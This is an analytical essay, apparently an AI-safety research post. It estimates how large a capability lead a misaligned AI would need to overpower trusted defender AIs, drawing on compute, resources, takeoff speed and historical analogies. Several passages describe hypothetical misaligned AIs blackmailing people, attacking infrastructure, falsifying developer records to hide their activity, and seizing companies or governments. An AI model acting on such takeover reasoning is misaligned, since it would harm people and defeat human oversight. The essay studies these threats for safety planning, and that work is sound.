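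The relative view can also account for delay by comparing the attacker with the defences already installed. If fitting air filters in most buildings takes two years, the filters in use were chosen two years ago, so a misaligned AI that is level with the best trusted AI has a two-year lead over that part of the defence. But attackers face delays too. Tom Davidson argued in the same discussion that a defender six months behind would probably be fine, because both a takeover and the large-scale construction of physical infrastructure would take years. His reply is persuasive for an attack that needs an army of robots, but much less so for one that needs only a small laboratory.

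### Attackers too weak to matter

Below some level of capability, even a very large lead over the defenders' AI poses little threat, because people can stop the attacker without any AI. In 2020, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 was well ahead of other language models, but it couldn't have taken over a small company, whatever its goals had been.

On the relative view, human society is itself a strong defender, and a weak AI has no lead over it. That is a fair description, but it leads to the same practical advice as the absolute view, which is that defenders don't need a trusted AI until misaligned AIs reach a certain level. That level may be lower than it seems if AIs that are individually no smarter than people could win by outnumbering them, as Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues.

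An AI below that level might also attack and fail. Otto and SammyDMartin think this is plausible if the AI expects its developer to replace it within months, since a small chance of success may then look better than none. It might also overestimate its chances. They imagine it attacking power grids and banks, blackmailing people for money, or trying to have known pathogens made. Such an attack could kill many people without coming close to a takeover.

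### How large a lead is tolerable

The two views are compatible if the size of the tolerable lead depends on how hard it is to defend. Tyre comes close to saying this. Tyre thinks the danger is greatest if some form of attack is cheap or easy to hide, and also either favours offence or lets a slightly smarter attacker beat a much better-equipped defender. Nuclear weapons strongly favour offence, but they are so expensive and difficult to make that only about nine countries have them. If no form of attack meets these conditions, Tyre thinks many reasonably well-aligned AIs could defeat even the most powerful AI in the world, provided it isn't too far ahead of the second-best and the AIs don't collude.

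The toy model of takeover plans makes the connection more exact. In that model, a plan was exactly as hard to block as to use. Suppose instead that blocking a plan takes *h* more points of capability than using it. The defenders' AI, at capability *D*, can then block only plans with a difficulty below *D* − *h*. The misaligned AI can use every plan between *D* − *h* and its own capability *M*, a range of *M* − *D* + *h* points. If the defenders are willing to leave a range of at most *w* points unprotected, the largest lead they can tolerate is

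*g* = *w* − *h*

If there is one workable plan per 50 points on average, as before, and the defenders will accept an 18% chance that the misaligned AI has a plan it can use, then *w* is 10 points. If plans are as hard to block as to use, the defenders can tolerate a lead of 10 points. If plans are 20 points easier to block, they can tolerate a lead of 30. But if plans are 40 points harder to block, the tolerable lead is −30, which means the trusted AI has to be 30 points ahead. At equal capability, the misaligned AI would then have about a 55% chance of finding a plan it could use.

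Absolute capability also matters if defence becomes harder at higher levels. Suppose that blocking a plan always takes 30% more capability than using it. When both AIs have a capability of 100, the misaligned one has about a 37% chance of having a usable plan. At 1,000, the chance is about 99%, although its lead is still zero. In the extreme case, where no defender could ever block a particular plan, the absolute view is correct, because danger begins as soon as the misaligned AI can use that plan, however capable the defenders' AI is.

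Real conflicts don't have a single *h*. The Course Correct defines the offence-defence balance as the ratio of the cost of an attack to the cost of defending against it, and says that this ratio depends on who is fighting and what the attacker wants. In its example, a country might have to spend three times as much as its mountainous neighbour to seize half of the neighbour's territory, but only as much as the neighbour to seize all of it, because the defenders would be spread too thin. Likewise, defenders might be able to tolerate a large capability lead if the AI is trying to seize a government, but only a small one if it is trying to survive in hiding.

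Strengthening one defence can also weaken another. The Course Correct imagines a country that walls off its borders and another country that then attacks it with biological weapons. The attacker had held back for fear that the disease would spread to its own people, and the walls removed that fear. A misaligned AI can't catch a disease, so it would have less reason to hold back in the first place.

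The balance also changes as technology improves. Stirrups helped mounted knights defeat infantry, then longbows and firearms made the knights vulnerable. Tyre expects each new generation of AI, perhaps only months after the last, to make new kinds of weapon possible, and thinks one of these weapons will eventually give the attacker a strong advantage. A 10-point lead that defenders could tolerate in one generation might therefore be too large in the next.

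## The case that resources and position decide

The relative and absolute views both attribute the danger to how capable the AIs are. A third view puts more weight on who controls computing power, money, machines and institutions. An army with slightly worse generals can still win if it has ten times as many soldiers, and an AI that already runs a country's power stations doesn't need the skill to break into them.

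### Winning by numbers

In 2022, the philanthropic grant-maker Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog Cold Takes that AIs could defeat humanity even if they were no smarter than people, because there could soon be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running a single copy, so a developer that has just trained one has enough computers to run a vast number of copies.

Karnofsky supposed that the first AI able to do whatever a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036. He assumed that training it would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then supply 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for a year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times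 the personnel of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each one.

A later estimate, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), started from the computers OpenAI actually had. It put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A person thinks at roughly 240,000 tokens per working day, so that output would match 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a programmer's daily work, which cuts the number to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI's final estimate was 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it covers only tasks that the AI can do at all. The number has probably grown since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that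 capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

A workforce that large is useful only if someone can organise it. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a self-described non-specialist's reply to Karnofsky, expresses doubt that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that most industries could use them. It still calls Karnofsky's conclusion plausible, because a takeover probably wouldn't need that many.

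### Defenders can make copies too

Karnofsky considers a case in which all the AIs are on the same side. He supposes that developers consistently build AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, then compares the AIs' numbers and resources with people's. One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI and will keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs all have goals different from ours and are willing to cooperate.

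If some of the AIs are trustworthy, defenders can copy them as easily as a misaligned AI can copy itself. Defenders also begin with nearly all the computers, money, factories and soldiers, while an escaped AI has to steal, earn or rent everything it uses. If it finds a good way to make money or gain influence, defenders can often do the same thing on a larger scale.

No developer had most of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing power then in operation, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Even if a misaligned AI had taken over all of OpenAI's computers, the rest of the world would have had about six to nine times as much. But many of those computers were being used to pick posts for social media feeds or generate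 images, and their owners might have been slow to turn them over to defence. The defenders' advantage could also shrink. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years.

### Quality against quantity

Suppose the defenders' AI is a few months behind the misaligned one but runs on ten times the computing power. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) give a rough idea of how long a lag the extra computing power could make up for. AISI measures a model's time horizon on hacking tasks, which is how long a task can take a human expert before the model's chance of completing it drops below 80%. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 when testers allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million.

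So 20 times the tokens gave seven times the horizon. If the gain is smooth, ten times the tokens would give about 4.5 times the horizon, or slightly more than two doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that the best models' horizon doubles every 4.7 months, so ten times the computing power would seem to make up for a ten-month lag.

That is probably too generous, because older models gain less from extra tokens than newer ones do. At the larger budget, the horizon has recently doubled every 40 to 50 days, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Two doublings on that trend take only about three months, so a trusted AI three months behind would match the misaligned one. A trusted AI six months behind would still be weaker, despite having ten times the computing power.

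Defenders could also have many copies attempt the same task separately and use the best result. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proved how much this helps. If two sides have equally good AIs, and one makes ten attempts while the other makes one, each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins ten times out of 11. That is an advantage of 400 Elo points, and each further tenfold increase in attempts adds another 400. A misaligned AI would cancel the advantage of ten attempts if each of its own attempts were as good as the trusted AI's best of ten.

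The extra attempts help this much only if somebody can tell which one is best. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well AIs organise scattered information, combining three runs by consensus or majority vote changed the average score by at most half a point. Using the correct answers to pick the best run would have added 4.5 points.

### Which tasks reward numbers

Running more copies of an AI should help with searching code for flaws, because an AI can often test whether a suspected flaw is real. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the security company AISLE then showed that many cheaper open models could identify flaws that Mythos had found, but only with detailed hints about where to look and what to look for. Defenders wouldn't have all those hints,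 but with enough copies of a model they could examine every part of their code.

Even in this kind of search, a weaker model can run out of flaws it can find. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) compares models searching 12 targets in the core of Windows. xAI's Grok found 18 flaws with its first million tokens per search, 6 with its second and 1 with its third. OpenAI's Sol found 51 with its first million and another 43 with its third. Only one rival found more than 51 with all three million, so tripling the budget usually didn't make up for a weaker model. But weaker models could be better value, since DeepSeek's 19 flaws cost $11 each and Sol's first 51 cost about $29 each.

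A model in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) helps to explain this pattern. The rate at which a searcher finds flaws is proportional to *T*^−α, where *T* is the amount of searching done so far and α is high for a searcher that is good at finding only certain kinds of flaw. Ten times as much searching then finds 10^(1−α) times as many flaws, which is about three times as many if α is 0.5 but only about a quarter more if α is 0.9. A creative searcher therefore eventually overtakes a faster one that keeps looking for the same kinds.

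Running more copies of an AI may help least with finding an idea that nobody else has. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of thinking of it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 copies will. If the chance is one in a billion, even a million copies will almost certainly fail. Liu and colleagues suggest that an AI working on a problem for a long time commits early to one approach and then mostly refines it. On a packing puzzle, three separate sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points using the same total number of tokens, but ten short sessions did worse than either. In a programming contest, the ten best human contestants kept improving after the AIs had levelled off, and eventually overtook them. Defenders looking for new ideas might therefore gain more from adding talented people than from adding copies.

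More computing power may not be enough to close all of a lead. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that older ones couldn't, and by solving them more reliably, rather than by using fewer tokens. Ten times the usual inference budget raised scores on very hard mathematics problems by about 12 percentage points, but over 600 times the usual budget raised scores on a medical test by only 0.3 points. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, includes a similar limit. In its example, running an AI on up to 100 times the computing power can increase its effective computing power tenfold, but no increase is enough if the task is too complex for the model.

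These differences matter because attackers and defenders may need different things. Ten times the computing power would help defenders check a power company's code but might not help them foresee a new kind of weapon.

### Resources without a fight

People may give a misaligned AI resources that it would otherwise have to seize. Karnofsky expects companies to put AIs to work throughout the economy because it is profitable, and perhaps to let them operate robots and weapons. Misaligned AIs could behave well for years while their numbers and responsibilities grew.

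In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world in which AIs run factories, data centres and investment firms, and also do most of the monitoring and law enforcement. He thinks they would quite likely succeed if they all wanted to disempower humanity. He expects AIs to have this ability even in futures that go well, where they don't want to use it. By contrast, he thought humanity would probably have been fine if all the AIs in use at the time of his talk had turned against it.

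An AI could also use a small organisation to gain control of a larger one. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines AIs taking over the company that built or bought them, and the company then taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than by fighting it. A commenter argued that an AI controlling more than half of the world's economic output could probably win by military force alone, which puts an upper limit on the resources an AI would need. An AI that can persuade or deceive the people in charge would need much less.

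Two equally capable misaligned AIs could therefore need very different leads. An escaped AI that people are hunting needs to run its copies where people can't switch them off. Karnofsky suggests that it could hack into servers, or recruit people to rent property and computers on its behalf. This might be easier if people had chosen to run very few AIs, because plenty of computers would then be available to rent. But the AI would still start with almost nothing, and each hack or recruitment could expose it.

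The other AI's developer has misplaced confidence in it. The AI could operate from the developer's servers and falsify the records to make its activity look like ordinary work. It might not have to hide much computing use, because AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power.

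People can stop trusting a misaligned AI, however, as the American government does in the AI Futures Project's scenario with close competitors. This is more likely if a trusted AI is capable enough to take over the work, so a smaller lead can also weaken the misaligned AI's position.

### How much the lead weighs

A simple formula can combine a lead with an advantage in computing power. Let *L* be the misaligned AI's lead in months, *R* the defenders' usable computing power divided by the misaligned AI's, and *k* the number of months of lead that ten times the computing power makes up for. Then

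effective lead = *L* − *k* × log₁₀ *R*

Suppose that a misaligned AI needs an effective lead of six months to win, and that *k* is three months, as in the hacking example:

| Misaligned AI's position | Defenders' computing power compared with its own | Lead it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped, on stolen or rented computers | 1,000 times as much | 15 months |
| Evenly matched | The same | 6 months |
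| In control of the leading developer's computers | One tenth as much | 3 months |

The first row is the most speculative, because AISI's comparison covered only a 20-fold difference in tokens. The last row probably understates the advantage of position, since the formula includes computers but not passwords, weapons or a president's attention. For tasks where greater numbers don't help, *k* is zero and the AI needs a six-month lead in every row.

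On this view, the lead is one factor among several, and how much it matters depends largely on *k*. If *k* were 30 months, the side with more computers would usually win, and a lead of a few months would make little difference. If *k* were one month, even 1,000 times the computing power would make up for only three months of lead.

Researchers could measure *k* more directly by having older models defend networks against newer ones, varying the models' ages and computing power separately. The lead would be the most important factor if a defender three months behind kept losing even with 100 times the computing power, and much less important if ten times the computing power were enough to hold off a model a year newer. The same experiment would be more informative on tasks where nobody can quickly check an answer, such as countering propaganda or planning for an unfamiliar disease. To measure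 the value of position, researchers could give one model an employee's access to a simulated company, then measure how much more capable an outside attacker must be to do the same damage.

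## How long a lead must be at different speeds of progress

Suppose such experiments showed that defenders can hold off an AI a year newer than their own. A one-year lag might still become dangerous later, because AI could improve far more in a year once AIs do most of the research.

A trusted AI that is four months behind lacks whatever the leader has gained in those four months, which is more when progress is faster. Multiplying the lead by the speed of progress converts it into months of progress at today's pace:

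| Speed of progress | 2-month lead | 4-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 3 times as fast | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 10 times as fast | 20 months | 40 months | 60 months |

At ten times today's pace, a four-month lead equals 40 months of progress at today's pace. The ECI has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so that lead would be about 47 points, nearly six times the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and three more to reach its reasoning model o3. The same four-month lead might therefore be like pitting o3 against the first ChatGPT. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that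 even two months would be a very wide gap during a fast takeoff.

The same arithmetic gives the longest lag that defenders can tolerate. If they can cope with an AI that is 12 months ahead at today's pace, they can be at most four months behind when progress is three times as fast, and about five weeks behind when it is ten times as fast. This assumes that the lead stays the same in months as progress speeds up, which it may not.

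### Thirty years in the Industrial Revolution

In 2019, Kokotajlo tried to use history to estimate how long a lead would have to be. He had heard Christiano say that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. So he asked what lead would have been enough to dominate the world during the Industrial Revolution and the modern era that followed. His answer was 30 years. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier.

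His evidence was mostly military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought a single ship of a new type could often defeat a whole fleet of the old type. In a dogfight, newer planes would keep shooting down planes built 30 years earlier until they ran out of ammunition. Small, technologically advanced countries also conquered huge empires, and a few great powers divided up much of the world.

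Thirty years of progress takes three years if technology advances 10 times as fast, and 0.3 years (just under four months) if it advances 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo therefore conjectured that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. His multiples differ from those in the table above because he compared future technology with that of the Industrial Revolution, not with today's AI.

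He also described a takeoff in which the leader's advantage shrinks to six months, and compared this to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. That comparison implies progress 30 to 300 times as fast, so he presumably expected it to have sped up further by then. At his original 10 to 100 times, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and it reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

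### How well the analogy holds

Kokotajlo's historical claim about a 30-year lead in everything has never been tested directly, because no country has ever been that far ahead of all its rivals. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 didn't lead to world domination, but this doesn't refute the claim, because the monopoly was only a four-year lead in a single kind of weapon.

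A more serious problem with Kokotajlo's comparison is that its armies bring their equipment with them. If the Germany of 1939 had appeared in 1910, it would have arrived with thousands of tanks and planes that it had spent years building. An AI that invents weapons 30 years ahead of their time still has to build them, starting with today's factories. Britain faced the same difficulty after it launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906. The ship made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, so Britain had to build a new fleet, and Germany began building similar ships the following year.

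The analogy therefore works fully only if construction speeds up as much as invention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. If that took four years, technology would advance 25 times as fast as usual, and 30 years' worth of inventions would take about 14 months. Producing them in large numbers could take much longer.

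Kokotajlo estimated the lead needed to defeat the whole world, but a misaligned AI might need a smaller lead if people were already handing it control of companies and weapons.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo still held that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough to dominate the world, and that leads this long are reasonably common today. He gave up his argument that the leader would probably keep such a lead for several years, because faster progress tends to shrink a lead measured in time. He also argued that for much of history even a 30-year lead probably wasn't enough, which fits the idea that the necessary lead gets shorter as technology speeds up.

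That is thin support for a range as precise as 0.3 to 3 years. When a reader questioned the model, Kokotajlo called the range a guesstimate and said it would be good to find data showing that the necessary lead had shrunk as people produced ideas faster. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same.

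### How fast AI could improve itself

How much a month of lead will be worth depends largely on whether there is a software intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress driven by AIs improving AI software, without more hardware. Davidson and Houlden, writing for the research group Forethought, modelled how fast one could be. Their model starts when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. These AIs improve the company's software, which gives it more and better AI researchers to improve the software further. Davidson and Houlden assume the company gets no more chips and nobody pauses to check whether the new AIs are safe.

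They ran the model many times with different assumptions, and counted how often it squeezed several years of ordinary AI progress into a short period:

| Progress at the 2020–2024 pace | Chance of it happening within a year | Chance of it happening within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

If a misaligned AI kept a four-month lead throughout, there would be about a 40% chance that at some point this lead was worth at least three years of progress at the 2020–2024 pace. The ECI's growth rate has almost doubled since early 2024, so those three years might be worth closer to 18 months at today's pace.

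The results depend mainly on three guesses. Two of them are how much the AI researchers speed up software progress when they first take over the research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Estimates of the initial speed-up from surveys of human researchers and a simple economic model ranged from 10 to 28 times, but Davidson and Houlden used a median of 8, partly because earlier AIs would already have found the easiest improvements. They put the limits of software 6 to 16 years away at recent rates of progress.

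The remaining guess, *r*, is how many times software doubles in quality when the total research effort put into it doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement in the AI researchers more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden started with an estimate of 1.4, based on data on image-recognition software. They raised it to about 4 because better software also makes AIs more capable, then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because the company would have no new hardware and software might become harder to improve. They allowed for values from 0.4 to 3.6.

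Each time software doubles, the model calculates how long the next doubling will take:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

*p* measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel, and its median is 0.3. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. If the AI researchers make progress 8 times as fast, the first doubling takes about 11 days. With *r* at 1.2, the next doubling takes about 3% less time. But *r* falls as software approaches its limits. After about eight doublings, it drops below 1 and progress begins to slow.

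With every parameter at its median, software doubles about 26 times in the first year. At the old rate of four doublings a year, that would have taken six and a half years. Davidson and Houlden attribute only half of recent AI progress to software, so the 26 doublings amount to a little over three years of overall progress at the old pace. Software doubles about 12 times in the first four months, so a four-month lead over that period is equivalent to about 18 months of progress at the 2020–2024 pace.

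Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. The model probably underestimates progress by keeping the number of chips fixed, but it may overestimate it by ignoring most of the improvements that weaker AIs would make beforehand. The broader conclusion is more plausible: AI progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as it has been and might be ten times as fast, but is unlikely to be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

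Other forecasts also allow for both fast and slow takeoffs. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after an AI that can do all of a company's coding, and a 60% chance that the gap would be less than three years. He later said on AXRP that his median was two years, with about a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. A six-month lead would be half of a one-year takeoff but only a twentieth of a ten-year one.

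The fastest of these takeoffs now look less likely. The same group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) accounted for the time companies need to train new models with improved methods, and found that this made takeoff somewhat slower. Davidson and Houlden had tried a similar correction, but it hardly changed their results.

### Six months behind

In July 2025, a month before Tom Davidson and Houlden wrote the Forethought paper, Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether a company with an aligned AI could protect the world if it was six months behind a misaligned superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought six months was probably too long because the stronger AI might think of a strategy the defenders hadn't foreseen, or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He would have preferred several companies within three months of the frontier.

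Davidson thought such a delay was tolerable because construction and a takeover would take years. If so, he argued, a world where only one company solves alignment is much safer than it seems, even if that company isn't in the lead. He also saw this as a reason not to merge all the leading companies into a single project.

Neither of them offered a calculation, but a simple one shows where they differ. Suppose that after reaching some level of capability, a misaligned AI needs *B* months to take over, and that defenders whose AI has reached the same level need *C* months to put their countermeasures in place. If the defenders' AI is *L* months behind, they will be ready in time if

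*L* + *C* < *B*

In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027 and attacks in mid-2030, so *B* is about 30 months. Defenders six months behind would have 24 months to install air filters, secure power stations and build defences against drones. This formula doesn't include the speed of AI progress, so Davidson could be right even if progress were ten times as fast as today, making the six-month lead equal to five years of progress at today's speed.

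But if the AI could win in two months by hacking alone, defenders six months behind would be too late unless their existing defences held. The formula also assumes the defenders know what to prepare for, but the misaligned AI keeps improving during those 30 months and may find a better plan. This is close to Kokotajlo's first worry.

If the outcome depends on finding better strategies or breaking into computers, the tolerable lead shrinks as AI progress speeds up. But if the AI first has to build factories and robots, the tolerable lead depends mainly on how long that takes.

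Construction may speed up too. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, suggests that robots building more robot factories could plausibly raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year, and that within a decade at most the leaders' economies would far outgrow those of countries left behind. If two economies both grew by 30% a year, a six-month lead would make one only about 14% larger than the other, and doubling its rival's size would take a lead of more than two and a half years. If robot factories doubled every six months, however, a six-month lead would mean twice as many factories.

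*AI 2027* has a long delay before the attack, but it only partly supports Davidson. Lifland told AXRP that humanity has effectively lost by the end of 2027, before most of the construction begins. He didn't feel strongly about how long the AIs wait before attacking, because AIs that already control the situation lose little by waiting.

People's trust in the AI decides the outcome in the scenario. Lifland expects that within months of handing work over to such an AI, its developer might let it make basically all the strategic decisions, and that the government would soon rely on it too. A trusted AI that arrives six months later might be capable enough to help but unable to get the money, computers or legal authority it needs from anyone in power. Davidson's argument therefore depends on defenders keeping their independence while the misaligned AI builds.

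Superintelligence may not speed up the handover of control to AI as much as it speeds up research, because people still choose when to hand over control. If a company waited six months before letting a new AI make strategic decisions, a trusted AI six months behind would have time to reach the new AI's level and help check it.

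## Whether a lead grows before defenders catch up

These calculations take the length of the lead as given. But both AIs keep improving, so a lead of four months today might be one month or a year by the time defenders need their AI.

### Two developers on one growth curve

Suppose two developers improve along exactly the same curve, but one started *T* months after the other. If the leader's level at time *t* is *f*(*t*), the follower's is *f*(*t* − *T*). The follower reaches every level *T* months after the leader did, so the clock-time lead is always *T*. What happens to the ratio of their levels depends on the shape of the curve:

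| Growth | Leader's level | Leader's level ÷ follower's | Ratio over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *bt* | *t* ÷ (*t* − *T*) | Falls towards 1 |
| Exponential | *A* × 2^(*t*/*d*) | 2^(*T*/*d*) | Stays constant |
| Faster than exponential | *A* ÷ (*s* − *t*) | 1 + *T* ÷ (*s* − *t*) | Rises without limit |

Here *b* is the gain per month, *d* is the doubling time, *A* sets the scale, and *s* is the date at which the last curve would become infinite. For a numerical run of each, suppose the leader starts at 100 and the follower, six months behind, starts at 50:

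| Growth | Start | After 3 months | After 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 to 50 (ratio 2) | 125 to 75 (1.7) | 142 to 92 (1.5) |
| Exponential | 100 to 50 (2) | 141 to 71 (2) | 178 to 89 (2) |
| Faster than exponential | 100 to 50 (2) | 200 to 67 (3) | 600 to 86 (7) |

Under linear growth, the leader stays 50 points ahead, but its relative lead shrinks, and after ten years the scores are 1,100 and 1,050. Under exponential growth, the leader always has twice the follower's level. In the last row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. After 5.9 months, the leader has 61 times the follower's level, although the follower is still six months behind.

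This kind of growth has to slow down eventually, because nothing real becomes infinite. Suppose it stops at a ceiling of 6,000, which the leader reaches after 5.9 months and the follower reaches six months later. For about five of those six months, the leader's level is more than ten times the follower's. So even when a lead grows explosively, the follower's delay limits how long the advantage lasts, and a misaligned AI that needs a year to take over would have to keep its rivals from catching up.

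Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its capabilities index (ECI) has risen in a straight line since September 2024. A follower on the same line would stay the same number of points behind, so the straight line doesn't mean that followers are catching up in any useful sense. Only differences between ECI scores count, because the index's zero point is arbitrary and ratios of scores therefore mean little. If every extra 14 points multiplied the length of the tasks an AI can do by the same factor, a straight line on the index would be exponential growth in task length.

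Developers can also improve at different rates. Over the same period, models that reason at length before answering advanced by 14 points a year, and other models by 6. A developer that never adopted the method would have fallen 8 points further behind every year.

### Hoarded ideas

In Kokotajlo's model of competing projects, a leader can hoard its discoveries, so rivals have to rediscover them. He originally argued that such a leader would probably keep its lead for several years and might well extend it.

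In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he traces his mistake to this step, where he had treated a growing hoard as a growing lead in time. The two are related by a simple formula:

clock-time lead = private ideas ÷ ideas the follower gains per month

If the leader has 1,200 private ideas and the follower gains 100 a month, the lead is 12 months. If both then speed up tenfold, the follower gains 1,000 a month, and the same 1,200 ideas give a lead of only 1.2 months. To stay 12 months ahead, the leader would need 12,000 private ideas. Kokotajlo judged that keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years during the 20th century. Readers had often attacked this step of the argument, but as far as he could tell, none had noticed the mistake.

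The lead shrinks like this only if most of the leader's new ideas come from a public pool that the follower can use too, so the leader's share of the research matters a great deal. A small extension of the model shows how much. Suppose the leader discovers a share *q* of its new ideas itself and hoards them, while the follower gets only the public ones. Suppose also that the number of ideas doubles every *d* months. In the long run the follower has (1 − *q*) times as many ideas as the leader, and the clock-time lead settles at

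*d* × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *q*))

whatever it was at the beginning. If ideas double every six months, a leader that does 10% of the research ends up about four weeks ahead. One that does 30% ends up three months ahead, and one that does half ends up six months ahead.

Kokotajlo made an exception for a leader of this kind. He thought, without giving a calculation, that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive strategic advantage. Three months is slightly below his range of 0.3 to 3 years, so the exception seems to require either slower doublings or a company whose share of research keeps rising. A rising share is quite possible, since the company could use its private ideas to do more research.

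Kokotajlo told a commenter that the corrected argument leads to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion, because the more projects a takeoff is spread across, the harder it is for any of them to stay ahead. But he still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past. During the Industrial Revolution, spies had decades to steal from an entire economy. In a takeoff, they might have a few months to steal from one well-guarded company, and spying probably wouldn't speed up as much as AI research. He also said he was confused, because the model seemed to conflict with his reading of history, in which power has become more and more concentrated.

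### When the leader's own AIs do the research

Publicly shared research would matter much less if a developer's own AIs did nearly all its research. A better AI would then be a better researcher, and the leading developer could speed up without its rivals. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the condition under which this process would accelerate.

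For a lead to grow, *r*, the number of software doublings that each doubling of research effort brings, has to be above 1, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. Each time software doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, so doublings get faster only if *r* is above 1.

If the first doubling takes six months, and twice as many AI researchers really do get through twice as much work, the next ones go as follows:

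| *r* | Research needed for the next doubling | Months taken by successive doublings | Ratio of leader to follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 6, 12, 24 | Falls towards 1 |
| 1 | Twice as much | 6, 6, 6 | Stays constant |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 6, 4.2, 3 | Rises without limit |

These rows correspond to the growth curves above. An *r* of 0.5 gives linear growth and an *r* of 1 gives exponential growth. If *r* stayed at 2, software would double infinitely many times in less than 21 months, so *r* would have to fall at some point.

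Researchers can estimate *r* from past progress, when humans did the research. If software efficiency had doubled every six months while the number of researchers doubled every year, *r* would be about 2. In estimates Forethought collected, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and the cost of running one halved about every 3.6 months after November 2021. Forethought settled on a halving time of about six months for both. The halving time was longer for image recognition, at about 15 months, and much shorter for the video game *Dota*, at 25 days. Forethought concluded that *r* is probably above 1, meaning that software is improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing.

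The number of researchers is an imperfect measure of research effort, because researchers also had far more computing power for experiments each year. A company whose AIs had only a fixed number of chips might find the same improvements much harder to achieve. Training a new model can also take months, however fast the AI researchers think. Forethought accepts that both obstacles would slow progress but thinks an explosion could still happen, because with more efficient software, experiments and training runs would also need less computing power and finish sooner. Davidson and Houlden's later estimate of 1.2 allowed for some of these problems, and their range of possible values covers every row of the table.

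In their median run, software doubles every three months until AIs take over the research, so a follower four months behind has software about 2.5 times worse than the leader's. In the first four months after the leader's AIs take over, its software doubles about 12 times. When the follower's own AIs take over, its software is therefore about 4,000 times worse. The leader then slows down, and by the end of the year four months of progress amounts to fewer than seven doublings, which leaves the follower's software less than 130 times worse. These numbers describe how efficiently each company uses its chips, so an AI with 4,000 times better software wouldn't be 4,000 times as intelligent. They also hold only if the follower learns nothing from the leader. Still, they suggest that defenders would be in most danger a few months into the explosion, and that the gap would then narrow if they survived.

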